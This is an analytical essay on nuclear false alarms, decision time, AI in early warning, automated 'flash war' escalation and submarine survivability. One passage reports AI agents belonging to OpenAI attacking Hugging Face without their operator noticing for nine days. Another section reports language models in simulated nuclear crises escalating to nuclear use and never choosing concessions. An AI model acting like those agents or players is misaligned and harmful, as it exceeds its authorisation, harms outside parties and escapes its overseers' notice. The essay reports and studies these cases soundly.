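The assumption of a constant chance is convenient but doubtful, because an alarm still unresolved after ten minutes is probably harder than average. Suppose instead that half of all alarms are easy and take 1 minute to resolve on average, while the other half are hard and take 7. The overall average is still 4 minutes, but 12 percent of alarms remain unresolved after ten minutes, rather than 8 percent, and 44 percent after two minutes, rather than 61 percent. A leader with ten minutes would still face fewer unresolved alarms than one with two, but more than the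 simple model predicts.

The harm from waiting grows less smoothly than the benefit. If silo missiles can still be launched at the last useful moment, a leader can wait until then without losing any of them, but waiting a minute longer may mean losing the whole force. This suggests using every available minute, but the last useful moment may come earlier than the leader thinks. Hart and Goldwater pointed out that missiles from submarines could destroy sensors and command posts well before the land-based missiles arrived. A president who waits for more evidence could lose both the source of that evidence and the means of giving an order.

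### What a second sensor adds

A leader whose time is running out has to decide how likely the attack is. Probability theory has a rule for this, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds of attack after the evidence = odds before × strength of each piece of evidence

The strength of evidence is how many times more likely it is to appear if there is an attack than if there isn't. Suppose the odds of an attack are 1 to 1,000 before any alarm, and a satellite is 100 times more likely to raise an alarm when there is an attack than when there is none. A radar of the same quality then either confirms the alarm or does not.

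| Evidence | Odds of attack | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm yet | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Satellite alarm (× 100) | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| Satellite alarm and independent radar alarm (× 100 again) | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| Satellite alarm and a radar alarm that mostly repeats it (× 2) | 1 to 5 | 17% |
| Satellite alarm, but nothing on a radar that would detect 95% of attacks (÷ 20) | 1 to 200 | 0.5% |

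Even an alarm from a good satellite sensor is probably false, because attacks are so rare. Radar confirmation accounts for most of the rise in the probability of an attack, provided that whatever misled the satellite cannot also mislead the radar. The US warning system relies on satellites that detect heat and radars that detect solid objects, so sunlight on a cloud should not fool both. In 1979, a second command centre received its warning from the same computer as the first, so it learned almost nothing new.

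A radar's failure to detect anything is also evidence, as the last row shows. But the leader has to wait for it, because a missile takes minutes to rise into the radar's view. More time therefore helps mainly if new evidence will arrive in the meantime.

How sure a leader should be before launching depends on the harm done by launching on a false alarm (H) and the value of launching in time if the attack is real (V). If the probability of attack is q, launching looks like the lesser evil when q × V is greater than (1 − q) × H, which means q must exceed H ÷ (H + V). If H is nine times V, the threshold is 90 percent, which the two independent alarms barely pass. If H is 99 times V, the threshold is 99 percent, and the two alarms are not enough.

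V is smaller than it may seem, because launching stops no incoming warheads and saves only the missiles in silos, which matter less to a country that also has missiles at sea. Schelling objects that an enemy may be more tempted to attack a government it knows will wait. This is a serious reason to let the enemy believe that a launch is possible, but a weaker reason to launch, because if the warning is real, deterrence has already failed.

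A crisis raises the odds of an attack before any sensor gives a warning. If they rise from 1 to 1,000 to 1 to 10, a satellite alarm alone brings the probability of attack to 91 percent. US procedure once worked much like this. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes the nuclear scholar Bruce Blair, who wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about the enemy's intentions. Positive signs from any two were enough for high confidence in an attack. So if intelligence officers already expected one, a false alarm from a single sensor could produce high confidence. In a crisis, NORAD could also count a sensor's unexplained failure as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it.

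A government can reasonably take an alarm more seriously during a crisis. But intelligence about an enemy's intentions is a different kind of evidence from a radar track. The enemy may be preparing its forces because it has seen the government prepare, as in Schelling's spiral of mutual fear. In that case, a government that treats the enemy's preparations as independent evidence is counting its own alarm as a reason to believe the warning.

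### Two published estimates

In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) tried to estimate how often such alarms would lead to war by modelling the steps from a warning to a launch. They concluded that leaders would have almost no time to tell a false alarm from a real attack unless they adopted launch on warning, a policy of launching on sensor evidence before any warhead has landed. Under that policy, NORAD's data implied about a 50 percent chance of an alarm serious enough to trigger an attack during a lengthy crisis.

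A figure that high can come from a small risk per alarm. In 1979 there were 78 display conferences about possible threats, and at that rate there would be about 6.4 in a 30-day crisis. If each had an 8 percent chance of staying open for ten minutes, the chance that at least one did so would be 41 percent. With five minutes it would be 84 percent. This is an illustration, not Wallace and colleagues' calculation, but it shows why a safeguard that works more than nine times in ten may not be enough for a month-long crisis.

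Wallace told Peace Magazine that decision time could be less than a minute, partly because of Pershing II, a US missile then based in West Germany. The United States gave up that missile under a 1987 treaty, but submarines that patrol close to an enemy's coast can still leave similarly little time to decide.

Barrett and colleagues wanted an annual probability, so they also had to estimate how often crises occur. They drew a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must happen together to cause a disaster. For each kind of false alarm, they multiplied the number per year by the chance that it would get past each safeguard, and added the results. When they did not know a number, they used a range, and they ran the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn from those ranges.

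The estimates of decision time come from Wallace and colleagues, who distinguish two policies that both count as launch on warning in the broad sense. Under the cautious policy, the leader can launch only if satellites and radar both show an attack. Under the fast policy, either is enough. The last column below applies the exponential formula to the central values of these estimates, with a mean resolution time of 3.5 minutes, the middle of the range that Barrett and colleagues used.

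| Country warned and apparent attack | Evidence required | Time to decide | Chance a false alarm is still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, land-based missiles | Satellites and radar | 15 min | 1% |
| United States, land-based missiles | Either | 20 min | 0.3% |
| Russia, land-based missiles | Satellites and radar | 11 min | 4% |
| Russia, land-based missiles | Either | 16 min | 1% |
| United States, submarine missiles | Satellites and radar | 0 min | 100% |
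| United States, submarine missiles | Either | 3 min | 40% |
| Russia, submarine missiles | Either policy | 0 min | 100% |

Against land-based missiles, the fast policy gives the leader about five more minutes, but the leader may have to decide without the radar, which in the example above either raised the probability of attack from 9 percent to 91 percent or lowered it to 0.5 percent. Five more minutes does not seem worth that loss when the leader already has 11 or 15. Against submarine missiles, the cautious policy leaves no time, so a government that insists on launching before impact has a strong reason to act on one kind of sensor. Barrett and colleagues assume that both countries use the cautious policy in normal times and the fast one in a crisis.

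One estimate of the annual probability of a mistaken US or Russian launch has an average of 2 percent, a median of 0.9 percent, and a 90 percent range of 0.02 to 7 percent. About half the average risk comes from calm periods, so if leaders would never believe an alarm outside a crisis, the average falls to 1 percent and the median to 0.3 percent.

More time to decide greatly reduced the risk in their model. If both countries moved their missile submarines so far away that their missiles would take as long to arrive as land-based ones, and each believed that the other had done so, the median risk fell from 0.9 percent a year to 0.3. When they counted only crises, it fell from 0.3 percent to 0.03. If only one country moved its submarines, the risk still fell by almost half or more. The calculations held the number of alarms and the speed of resolving them constant, so the whole reduction came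 from having more time to assess each alarm.

The results depend heavily on how likely a leader is to launch on a serious false alarm, which nobody knows. Barrett and colleagues found one historical case, in 1995, when Yeltsin did not launch. A standard statistical method for so little evidence gave them an average launch probability of one in three for calm periods. They had no case from a crisis, so they treated every probability from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, which averages one in two. If most leaders would hold back, as Yeltsin did, the true risk could be far lower. The false-alarm figures were about 30 years old, because NORAD has not published new ones since the mid-1980s. The researchers also assumed that the Russian system works like the American one.

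Some weaknesses instead lower the estimated risk, since the model leaves out many ways in which warning systems can fail. The researchers checked their estimate against the 37 years up to 2012, which passed without such a war, but that record would rule out only an average risk above about 8 percent a year. They advise readers to give more weight to the ranges and trends than to any single number.

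The two estimates are closer than the figures of 50 percent and 0.9 percent suggest. Barrett and colleagues took one crisis in 50 years, or 2 percent a year, as the most likely rate. Multiplying that by a 50 percent chance of a serious alarm and a 50 percent chance that the leader launches gives 0.5 percent a year, which is between Barrett and colleagues' median and average for crises alone. But both teams used much the same false-alarm data and timings, including those of Marsh (1985), a thesis on the missile warning system, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

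### How AI could help with early warning

Supporters of AI in early warning hope it will give leaders more time or better evidence. AI already plays a modest part. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the United States uses "classic" AI, meaning software that follows written rules, to combine warning data from several command centres. The report, which summarises a workshop of 30 specialists, adds that the government is probably exploring machine learning, where software finds patterns in data for itself. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, told War on the Rocks in 2026 that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence and office work.

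According to Agahi, newer AI could help by combining satellite, radar and other intelligence faster than analysts can, comparing the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier missiles, and recognising when an odd reading comes from a broken sensor. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks.

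In the two models, combining data faster would lengthen the decision window by shortening assessment, and spotting a broken sensor would shorten the average time to resolve an alarm. Only the ratio of these two times matters in the exponential formula, so resolving alarms twice as fast helps as much as having twice as long to decide. Such software might catch a fault like the one in June 1980, because a chip that inserts random 2s produces numbers unlike those of any real attack.

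Fewer false tracks would mean fewer alarms, but each remaining alarm would be stronger evidence of an attack. If the software halved the satellite's false alarms without missing any more real missiles, a satellite alarm would raise the probability of attack to 17 percent instead of 9. Leaders would have more reason to fear each alarm, including the false ones, and officers would have less practice in dismissing false alarms.

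Some alarms begin with a real launch, and better recognition of missiles would not resolve those. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, in a training exercise. The area one of them might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to a White House memo in the National Security Archive. The threat assessment conference ended five minutes later, when officers had established that the missiles were landing in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east. Software that only confirmed the launch would have made the alarm look more serious. Calculating the landing point sooner could have saved some of those five minutes.

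### The illusion of buying time

Amoroso and colleagues doubt that leaders would gain any time. They call the hope an "illusion of buying time", because people would need extra time to check the AI's output. They give three reasons. Tests can show how often a system is right, but not whether a particular warning is right, and a single false detection could start a nuclear war. AI systems also make mistakes that a person looking at the same data would easily avoid. Finally, officers checking a warning may need to know the reasons behind it, which machine-learning systems often cannot give in a form that people can follow.

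If AI saves two minutes but officers need three to check its output, a five-minute decision window shrinks to four. Amoroso and colleagues say that checking "may offset" the time saved, but they have no measurements of either, and nobody else seems to have published any.

The strength of Amoroso and colleagues' argument depends on which checks AI adds. Officers already had to check warnings before AI, and they would still have to wait for the radar whatever software processed the satellite data. If they can examine the AI's output during that wait, the check adds no time. An engineer can also quickly verify a message that a particular sensor has stopped working by looking at that sensor. Checking takes longest when the AI draws on every available source to reach a verdict such as "attack, 97 percent", because no independent source is left to compare it with. Officers must then either reconstruct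 the AI's reasoning or trust its verdict. The argument is therefore much stronger against AI that judges whether an attack is under way than against AI that helps people find faults.

Even a quick and checkable verdict may have little evidence behind it. Engineers can measure how often a system raises false alarms, because every peaceful day provides data, but no nuclear missile attack has ever happened, so they have to estimate how it would respond to one from test launches and simulations. The figure of 100 for the strength of a satellite alarm would therefore be partly a guess. If the true figure could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000, the probability of attack after one alarm could be anywhere from 1 to 50 percent. Test launches give good data about what a missile looks like, but not about how an enemy might disguise an attack. The Federation of American Scientists workshop concluded that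 AI is riskiest where the stakes are high, real data are scarce and people have little chance to oversee it.

Shared errors are probably a greater danger than slow checking. Satellites and radars are valuable together because they fail for different reasons. If one AI model interprets both, or engineers train two models on the same simulated attacks, a single flaw could produce two matching alarms. The probability of attack would then be nearer 17 percent than 91, but the screen might still show 91. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, warns that errors could spread between linked systems and give leaders false confidence. Shanahan adds that leaders may not know that AI shaped the information they receive, because that information could come from intelligence or conventional weapons systems outside the nuclear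 chain of command. A designer can reduce this danger by keeping the satellite and radar assessments separate until a person has seen both, but this would lose some of the speed that AI was supposed to provide.

Automation bias would change the chance that a leader launches on an alarm that has not yet been confirmed or ruled out, without affecting the time available or the sensors. Barrett and colleagues had almost no evidence about that chance. AI could also lead people to use less of the time they have. Participants in the workshop feared that quick analysis would encourage quick decisions, so that an attempt to lengthen decision time would end up shortening it.

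The examples in this table start from a 5-minute window, a mean resolution time of 4 minutes and a sensor strength of 100. The changes are invented to show direction and rough size.

| Claim about AI | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Combines data faster | Decision window | 5 min becomes 7; alarms still open fall from 29% to 17% |
| Spots faulty sensors | Mean time to resolve an alarm | 4 min becomes 2; alarms still open fall from 29% to 8% |
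| Removes false tracks | Number of alarms and strength of each | Half as many; one alarm means 17% instead of 9% |
| Needs checking | Decision window | 2 min saved, 3 spent; alarms still open rise from 29% to 37% |
| Has few data on real attacks | Certainty about an alarm's strength | One alarm means anything from 1% to 50% |
| Makes the same error twice | Strength of the radar's confirmation | Two alarms mean 17% instead of 91% |
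| Encourages deference | Chance that a leader launches on an open alarm | Nobody has measured it |

Experiments could settle some of this. Researchers could give warning officers the same simulated alarms with and without AI, include some in which the AI is wrong, and measure how long the officers take to reach a correct conclusion. They could also test simpler changes, like those made after June 1980. NORAD stopped sending routine test messages in the format of a real attack, and added a display of what it was sending to other command posts. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer that, under most conditions, he should compare NORAD's data with the sensors' own before alerting the bombers. All these changes would have helped with the June 1980 fault without requiring AI. The workshop's participants knew of no US process for comparing AI with other ways of gaining time.

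Even instant analysis cannot help much if there is almost no time to decide. In the earlier example of a submarine missile with a 12-minute flight, software that assessed the warning instantly would leave the president two minutes, and 61 percent of false alarms would still be unresolved at the end of that time.

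## How automated responses can outrun the people in charge

A president with only two minutes to decide still makes the final decision, even if it is a bad one. But if two opponents both automate their responses, fighting can go through many rounds before anyone in either government has decided anything. Writers on military AI use the term "flash war" for a conflict that escalates this way, faster than people can understand or stop it.

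In a hypothetical example of how a clash might start, two countries, A and B, patrol a disputed strait with small drones and armed uncrewed boats. Each has programmed its software with rules of engagement that its lawyers have approved.

1. A faulty compass takes one of A's drones towards B's boats. B's sensors cannot distinguish this from the start of an attack.
2. The nearest boat jams the drone's radio, as its rules permit when an unidentified aircraft comes within a kilometre. The drone falls into the sea.
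3. A's software records the loss of a drone to hostile jamming. Its rules permit it to fire at a jammer, so one of A's boats launches a missile.
4. B's other boats fire at the boat that launched the missile. A's boats fire back, and more boats join in as they come within range.
5. Three minutes after the drone strayed, eleven boats are sinking. Duty officers in both capitals open reports that begin with an attack by the other side.

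Only the compass malfunctioned, and nobody disobeyed an order. Each government's records show authorised responses to an attack. An investigator with both sets of records could find the mistake, but neither government is likely to share its records in the first hour.

The name comes from finance, where trading software has caused "flash crashes" that sent share prices tumbling within minutes. Paul Scharre compared the danger to these crashes in CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018). He pointed out that stock exchanges can halt trading when prices move too fast, but battlefields have no such safeguard.

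Scharre worried mainly about accidents that spiral out of control. Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), gave more weight to the spread of the weapons and the instability they would add to a crisis. If two drone swarms are close together, each has to respond to signs of an attack almost at once or risk destruction. The political scientist Michael Horowitz has stressed what governments may do before any shot is fired. A government that fears losing a war at machine speed has a reason to strike early, and it cannot judge the danger well because it can count a rival's drones but not inspect their software. More reliable weapons would reduce the risk of Scharre's accidents, and keeping swarms apart would help with the problem Altmann and Sauer describe, but neither would do much about the fear that concerns Horowitz.

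Testing one side's software also cannot show how it will interact with an opponent's. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that beat the world's best player at the board game Go. Playing against itself, it developed strategies that experts described as "from an alternate dimension". A commander might likewise not know in what circumstances his own weapons would fire first. Leys doubts that engineers can remove this uncertainty, because an enemy could exploit a perfectly predictable weapon, and lessons from one generation of software may not apply to the next. His argument applies more to weapons that learn their tactics than to those, like Phalanx, that follow a short list of written conditions. But the boats in the strait also followed written conditions, and nobody had tested A's rules against B's.

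### What makes an exchange grow

A simple model shows what determines whether such an exchange grows. Suppose that each response is k times as strong as the one before and comes c seconds after it, and that people need h seconds to understand what is happening and stop it. Then:

strength of the latest response when people intervene = strength of the first act × k^(h ÷ c)

If a new automated response comes every 10 seconds and people need five minutes to decide, there is time for 30 responses before they do. If each response is 10 percent stronger than the last, the 30th is about 17 times as strong as the first act. If each is 10 percent weaker, the 30th has only about 4 percent of the first act's strength. The table shows the results for other numbers.

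| Case | k | c | h | Last response compared with the first act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.1 | 10 s | 300 s | 17 times |
| People intervene twice as fast | 1.1 | 10 s | 150 s | 4 times |
| Machines respond twice as fast | 1.1 | 5 s | 300 s | About 300 times |
| Responses grow half as much | 1.05 | 10 s | 300 s | 4 times |
| Responses match exactly | 1.0 | 10 s | 300 s | The same |
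| Responses shrink | 0.9 | 10 s | 300 s | 4 percent |
| Responses shrink, and machines respond twice as fast | 0.9 | 5 s | 300 s | 0.2 percent |

The response rule matters as much as speed. Making each response 5 percent larger than the last, instead of 10 percent, has about the same effect as halving the time people need. When k is below 1, each response is smaller than the last, and faster machines end the exchange sooner. The exchange can still do considerable damage, because the first act and all the responses add up to about ten times the first act alone. In the starting case, the total reaches about 180 times the first act within the five minutes.

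Under a rule of exact retaliation, each response should be as strong as the attack it answers, so k should equal 1. But if each side's software overestimates the damage it has suffered by 10 percent, k is 1.1, and the exchange grows even though both governments have ordered a proportionate response. One government can also limit an exchange by itself. If A's responses are 1.3 times as strong as the attacks they answer and B's are 0.7 times as strong, each pair of responses multiplies the strength by 0.91, so the exchange dies out, but B suffers more damage than it inflicts. A defence that only shoots down incoming weapons has a k of zero because it does no damage that would trigger a response from the other side's software. That is another reason to treat interception differently from an automatic strike on the launcher.

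The model assumes that k stays constant and that neither side runs out of weapons. In a real battle, k would probably change as losses mounted, and a patrol boat with four missiles can fire only four times. The results can therefore be used to compare rules, but not to predict the size of a battle.

Five minutes may also be optimistic for h, because people have to find out who did what. On 11–13 July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out that its own agents had probably carried it out until 20 July, nine days after the attack began, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). An armed force in a crisis would probably watch its systems more closely than a company running a test. But if a government's software attacked a rival and its officials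 took even an hour to discover this, they could sincerely deny it during that hour, and the rival would have good reason to think they were lying.

### RAND's wargame

Yuna Wong and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, used a wargame to explore whether machine speed could cause unwanted escalation, and published the results in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Wong described the scenario in a RAND interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance it, and all four had AI and autonomous weapons.

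The researchers had speculated that a war might consist of robots destroying one another while nobody much cared. In the game, the fighting escalated until people died, and Wong said it was "a different game after that". She also said the machines escalated in ways that people did not expect and could not manage. The report concludes that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation.

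Players also changed how much autonomy their weapons had to signal resolve. This is a recognised form of bargaining, since a threat is easier to believe if the person making it has given up the power to withdraw it. But it takes people out of the decision during a crisis, when mistakes are most dangerous. The other side cannot see a software setting, so it has to believe an announcement that might be a bluff or find out by provoking a response.

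Wong and colleagues expect machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. Burgess Laird, a co-author of the report, develops this point in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). A government might reduce its attacks to show restraint or make room for talks, while weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity respond to the lull by attacking. In the model, a weaker act then does not bring a weaker response. A government that expects its restraint to be met with attacks has less reason to try it.

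One game cannot show how likely any of this is. The autonomous weapons existed only on paper, so their behaviour reflected what people in 2020 expected of them. There was also no comparison game without autonomous weapons, which might have escalated just as far. Wong and colleagues call their work exploratory and recommend more games. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports on crisis games run in 2023 as a randomised trial with experienced players. It notes that claims about AI and instability, including flash wars, had barely been tested. A randomised trial can separate the effect of AI from the effect of a tense scenario, but a single game is better at turning up possibilities nobody had considered. Wong quotes Schelling, who took part in RAND's early wargames, as saying that even intelligent people cannot list the things that have not occurred to them.

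### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers can run many more games if software plays both sides. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both models announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the intention, without seeing the other's choice. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the affected side was told.

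News coverage concentrated on the figure of 95 percent, which AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes as how often the models "reached for the nuclear trigger". Payne reports this figure for two different counts, both of which are shares of games rather than of decisions. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for limited use on or near a battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games. Both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts and demonstrations, in 95 percent of games. A model's action reached the level of all-out nuclear war only three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times the accident rule raised a lesser nuclear action by GPT-5.2 to the maximum.

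Nine games were open-ended, and 12 had a deadline. Payne scored actions on a scale where tactical nuclear use began at 450 and all-out war was 1,000. GPT-5.2's median peak score rose from 175 in open-ended games to 900 in those with deadlines. By Payne's count, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. It won none of its open-ended games against the other models and 75 percent of those with deadlines. Claude's median peak score was about 850 in both kinds of game.

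These results do not show that hurrying made the models choose worse. The deadline was a number of turns, and nothing suggests that a model had less time to work out each move. The deadline meant that a side losing when it arrived would lose for good. This is more like the situation of a leader whose silo missiles will soon be destroyed than that of an officer with six seconds to think. Payne also acknowledges that the deadlines were part of the scenarios. Some of the games with deadlines involved the survival of a regime or the fear of a first strike, which might have raised the stakes even without a deadline.

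The games offer better evidence that the response rule matters. In a scenario about defending an alliance, Claude and Gemini reached threats of all-out nuclear attack, and the game ended after 16 turns. When GPT-5.2 played the same scenario against itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. Both games ran at one response per turn, so the difference came from how the players responded. More worryingly, none of the three models ever chose any of the eight options involving a concession, even when losing. Their mildest action was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7 percent of choices.

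Payne had no human players for comparison, so his results can't show whether people would have done better. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional US-China crisis. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how researchers framed the scenario. But that study used older models and a different scenario from Payne's.

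That sensitivity also means users may be able to make the models more cautious. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) adapted an earlier wargame in which eight countries, all played by the same language model, respond to one another for 14 simulated days. The game scores each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack. They tested two kinds of change that need no technical skill: lowering the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how random its output is, and adding fewer than 50 words to its instructions.

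| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Told to balance its objectives against the risk of an unwanted response | 4.61 | 28% |
| Told to consider how to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

The instruction to consider de-escalation also cut nuclear actions to zero. Adding a summary of research on escalation reduced the average score by only 8 percent. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

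That conclusion goes further than their evidence. They tested one small model, Mistral-7B, with ten runs for each change, and did not test the models or the game that Payne used later. Every version still led to some escalation. Their game also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. This may matter because GPT-5.2 was the most restrained model in Payne's open-ended games and lost all of those it played against the other models. A military that saw its software lose in this way might well remove the instruction that made it cautious. A government also cannot choose the settings for its opponent's software.

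More recent work suggests that language models do not always escalate. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson were surprised, and conclude that nobody yet knows where escalation in these games comes from. Another article in War on the Rocks calls it a "category error" to treat games without human players as wargames, because wargames are meant to show how people reason in a crisis. That is a good objection to using such games to predict what presidents would do, but it matters less if the aim is to find out how a particular model behaves before an armed force relies on it. However, none of these models was controlling weapons or responding at machine speed.

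### Slow missiles and reluctant leaders

Even if software can choose a response in a millisecond, a missile, ship or army still has to travel. If each side waits to be hit before it responds, c in the model cannot be shorter than a weapon's travel time. The next table uses round numbers for speed and distance, a k of 1.1 and five minutes for people to intervene.

| Forces | Time for one response to arrive | Responses in 5 minutes | Growth |
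|---|---|---|---|
| Software on connected networks | Under 1 s | More than 300 | Until no vulnerable computers remain |
| Drones 300 m apart, at 30 m/s | 10 s | 30 | 17 times |
| Warships 25 km apart, missiles at 850 m/s | 29 s | 10 | 2.6 times |
| Drones 6 km apart, at 30 m/s | 200 s | 1 | 1.1 times |
| Cruise missiles over 500 km, at 250 m/s | 33 min | None | None |
| Warships sailing 500 km at 15 m/s | 9 hours | None | None |

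Most of the forces that countries use to fight large wars move slowly enough that people would have time to intervene before the first response arrived. For example, an army that takes two days to reach a border cannot take part in a war that lasts five minutes. Even drones cannot sustain a rapid exchange when they are a few kilometres apart, so a government can slow a possible flash war by keeping its drones away from a rival's.

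Long distances offer less protection if each side's software responds to launches instead of impacts. Suppose sensors detect a launch within 30 seconds and software orders a larger salvo in return. Two sides 500 km apart could then launch ten salvos in five minutes, before any missile landed. Leaders would still have nearly half an hour to telephone each other, but they could not recall missiles already in flight unless officers could divert or destroy them through a data link. Flight time therefore helps people stop an escalation only if their forces can wait for the impact, or at least for a person's decision, before firing back.

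An AI Frontiers article objects on political grounds, arguing that leaders will not hand the most important decision of their lives to a machine, and that authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to do so than elected ones. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests by the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. It also points to the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, in which all sides used AI. US forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, and Iranian crews raced to fire hidden missiles and drones before US drones found them, in a cycle that one analysis called a "90-second war". Yet the war went on for months, and nobody has linked AI to the decision to start it.

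This is good evidence that machine-speed fighting need not produce a war that leaders cannot control. But the two sides were already at war, so it cannot show whether automated forces might turn a crisis into a war. A flash war also does not require leaders to delegate the decision to go to war. In the strait, they had delegated only permission to jam a drone and to fire at a jammer. Politicians who would never let software start a war might approve both without much debate, particularly if they would otherwise lose boats.

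No flash war has ever happened, but armed forces have had few chances to start one, because two rivals must both have automated their responses and placed those systems within reach of each other. According to AI Frontiers, the first direct clash between opposing military AI systems will probably be a real one rather than a test, since no country will reveal its best software beforehand. AI Frontiers also warns that leaders in a hurry tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. US officials proposed many of their most dangerous options during the first days of the Cuban missile crisis, then had time to reject them. Leaders who interrupt an automated exchange after five minutes may therefore still respond to it badly.

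### Where a flash war could still happen

Cyber operations reach their targets almost instantly, but the people in charge may need days to find out who attacked whom. The exchange dies out if both sides only isolate their networks, but if both let their software hack back, each response gives the other side a reason for the next. Such an exchange might soon run short of targets, because an attacker needs a weakness to exploit in each new target and defenders can repair weaknesses. The greater danger is probably how leaders respond if the exchange disables something like a power station.

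Short-range drone forces come closest to the conditions in the model because they can be within seconds of each other and are cheap enough for a commander to risk. A fight between drones alone might remain a costly accident that both governments choose to play down, as RAND researchers once speculated. That becomes much less likely if the drones are escorting crewed ships or flying over soldiers, because the first deaths may change what each government thinks it has to do. Keeping drones away from people could therefore matter as much as keeping them away from the enemy's drones.

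The most serious possibility is a local clash that damages the systems a nuclear power uses to detect an attack or command its forces. Laird imagines NATO trying to expel a Russian invasion force from the Baltic states in about 2030. Swarms of autonomous weapons attack air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic coast. NATO considers this an ordinary part of a conventional campaign, but Russia's nuclear forces may depend on some of the same radars and communications. Russia's leaders could therefore see the attack as the start of an attempt to disarm them and feel pressure to use nuclear weapons while they still can.

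In this scenario, people make every nuclear decision, and the machines need not escalate beyond their orders. The automated fighting may last only minutes and stay within a few hundred kilometres, so limits on physical speed do not prevent the danger. Russia's leaders would have to judge an ambiguous attack with fewer working sensors. They might also treat a silent radar as a sign of attack, as NORAD's procedures once allowed in a crisis. NATO's leaders could try to reassure them, but would first have to find out which radars their own weapons had destroyed.

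## Making it safe to wait

In the Baltic scenario, Russia's leaders would hurry because they feared losing their nuclear forces or the means of commanding them. A telephone call urging patience would not remove that fear, which might be justified. If they knew that enough missiles and communications would survive, they could spend a day finding out what had happened to their radars. Governments can gain this kind of time in several ways, some of which also give their opponents more time. All of them have drawbacks, and a few may create new reasons to hurry.

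### Submarines and the orders that reach them

A submarine carrying nuclear missiles can stay hidden at sea for two months or more. Because an enemy cannot destroy a submarine it cannot find, the submarine's government doesn't have to retaliate within ten minutes and can still do so a week later. No improvement in radar or software could gain as much time. The main drawback is the expense. The United States expects to spend well over $100 billion on 12 submarines to replace its present 14.

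Submarines must also be able to receive orders, but seawater blocks most radio signals. Navies use very low frequencies, which penetrate a few metres of water but need enormous transmitters that an enemy can easily locate, so the US Navy also has aircraft that can transmit from a trailing wire several kilometres long. In *Loose cannons*, Blair (2020) called for a "robust and enduring" command system so that a president could rely on retaliating after an attack. Britain has a simpler fallback, in which each new prime minister writes a letter to the commander of each missile submarine, who opens it only if an attack seems to have destroyed the government.

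Weak communications can tempt an opponent to attack and make a defender afraid to wait. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes wargames in which other researchers gave some players a way to hack the opponent's nuclear command system. Many of those players used it. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the groups with such a tool went on to launch a nuclear attack. A leader who suspects that their own command system is vulnerable has a reason to launch while orders still get through, even if the country's submarines are well hidden.

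### What better tracking could do

*Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk podcast with two former US officials, raises the possibility that AI could make the oceans "transparent". It might help by picking out a submarine's faint sound from a noisy ocean, or by combining sonar, satellite and other data that mean little separately. But an attacker who wants to escape retaliation has to find every submarine at sea at about the same time. If the chance of finding each one is p, and the searches succeed or fail independently, the chance of finding all n is pⁿ.

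| Chance of finding each submarine | One at sea | Four at sea | Eight at sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 90% | 66% | 43% |
| 99% | 99% | 96% | 92% |

A large fleet's size therefore protects it until tracking becomes very good. Britain and France, which each keep at least one submarine at sea, have much less of this protection. Assuming that each submarine's chance of being found is independent also overstates the fleet's safety, because submarines of one class make similar noises, and a method that finds one may find them all.

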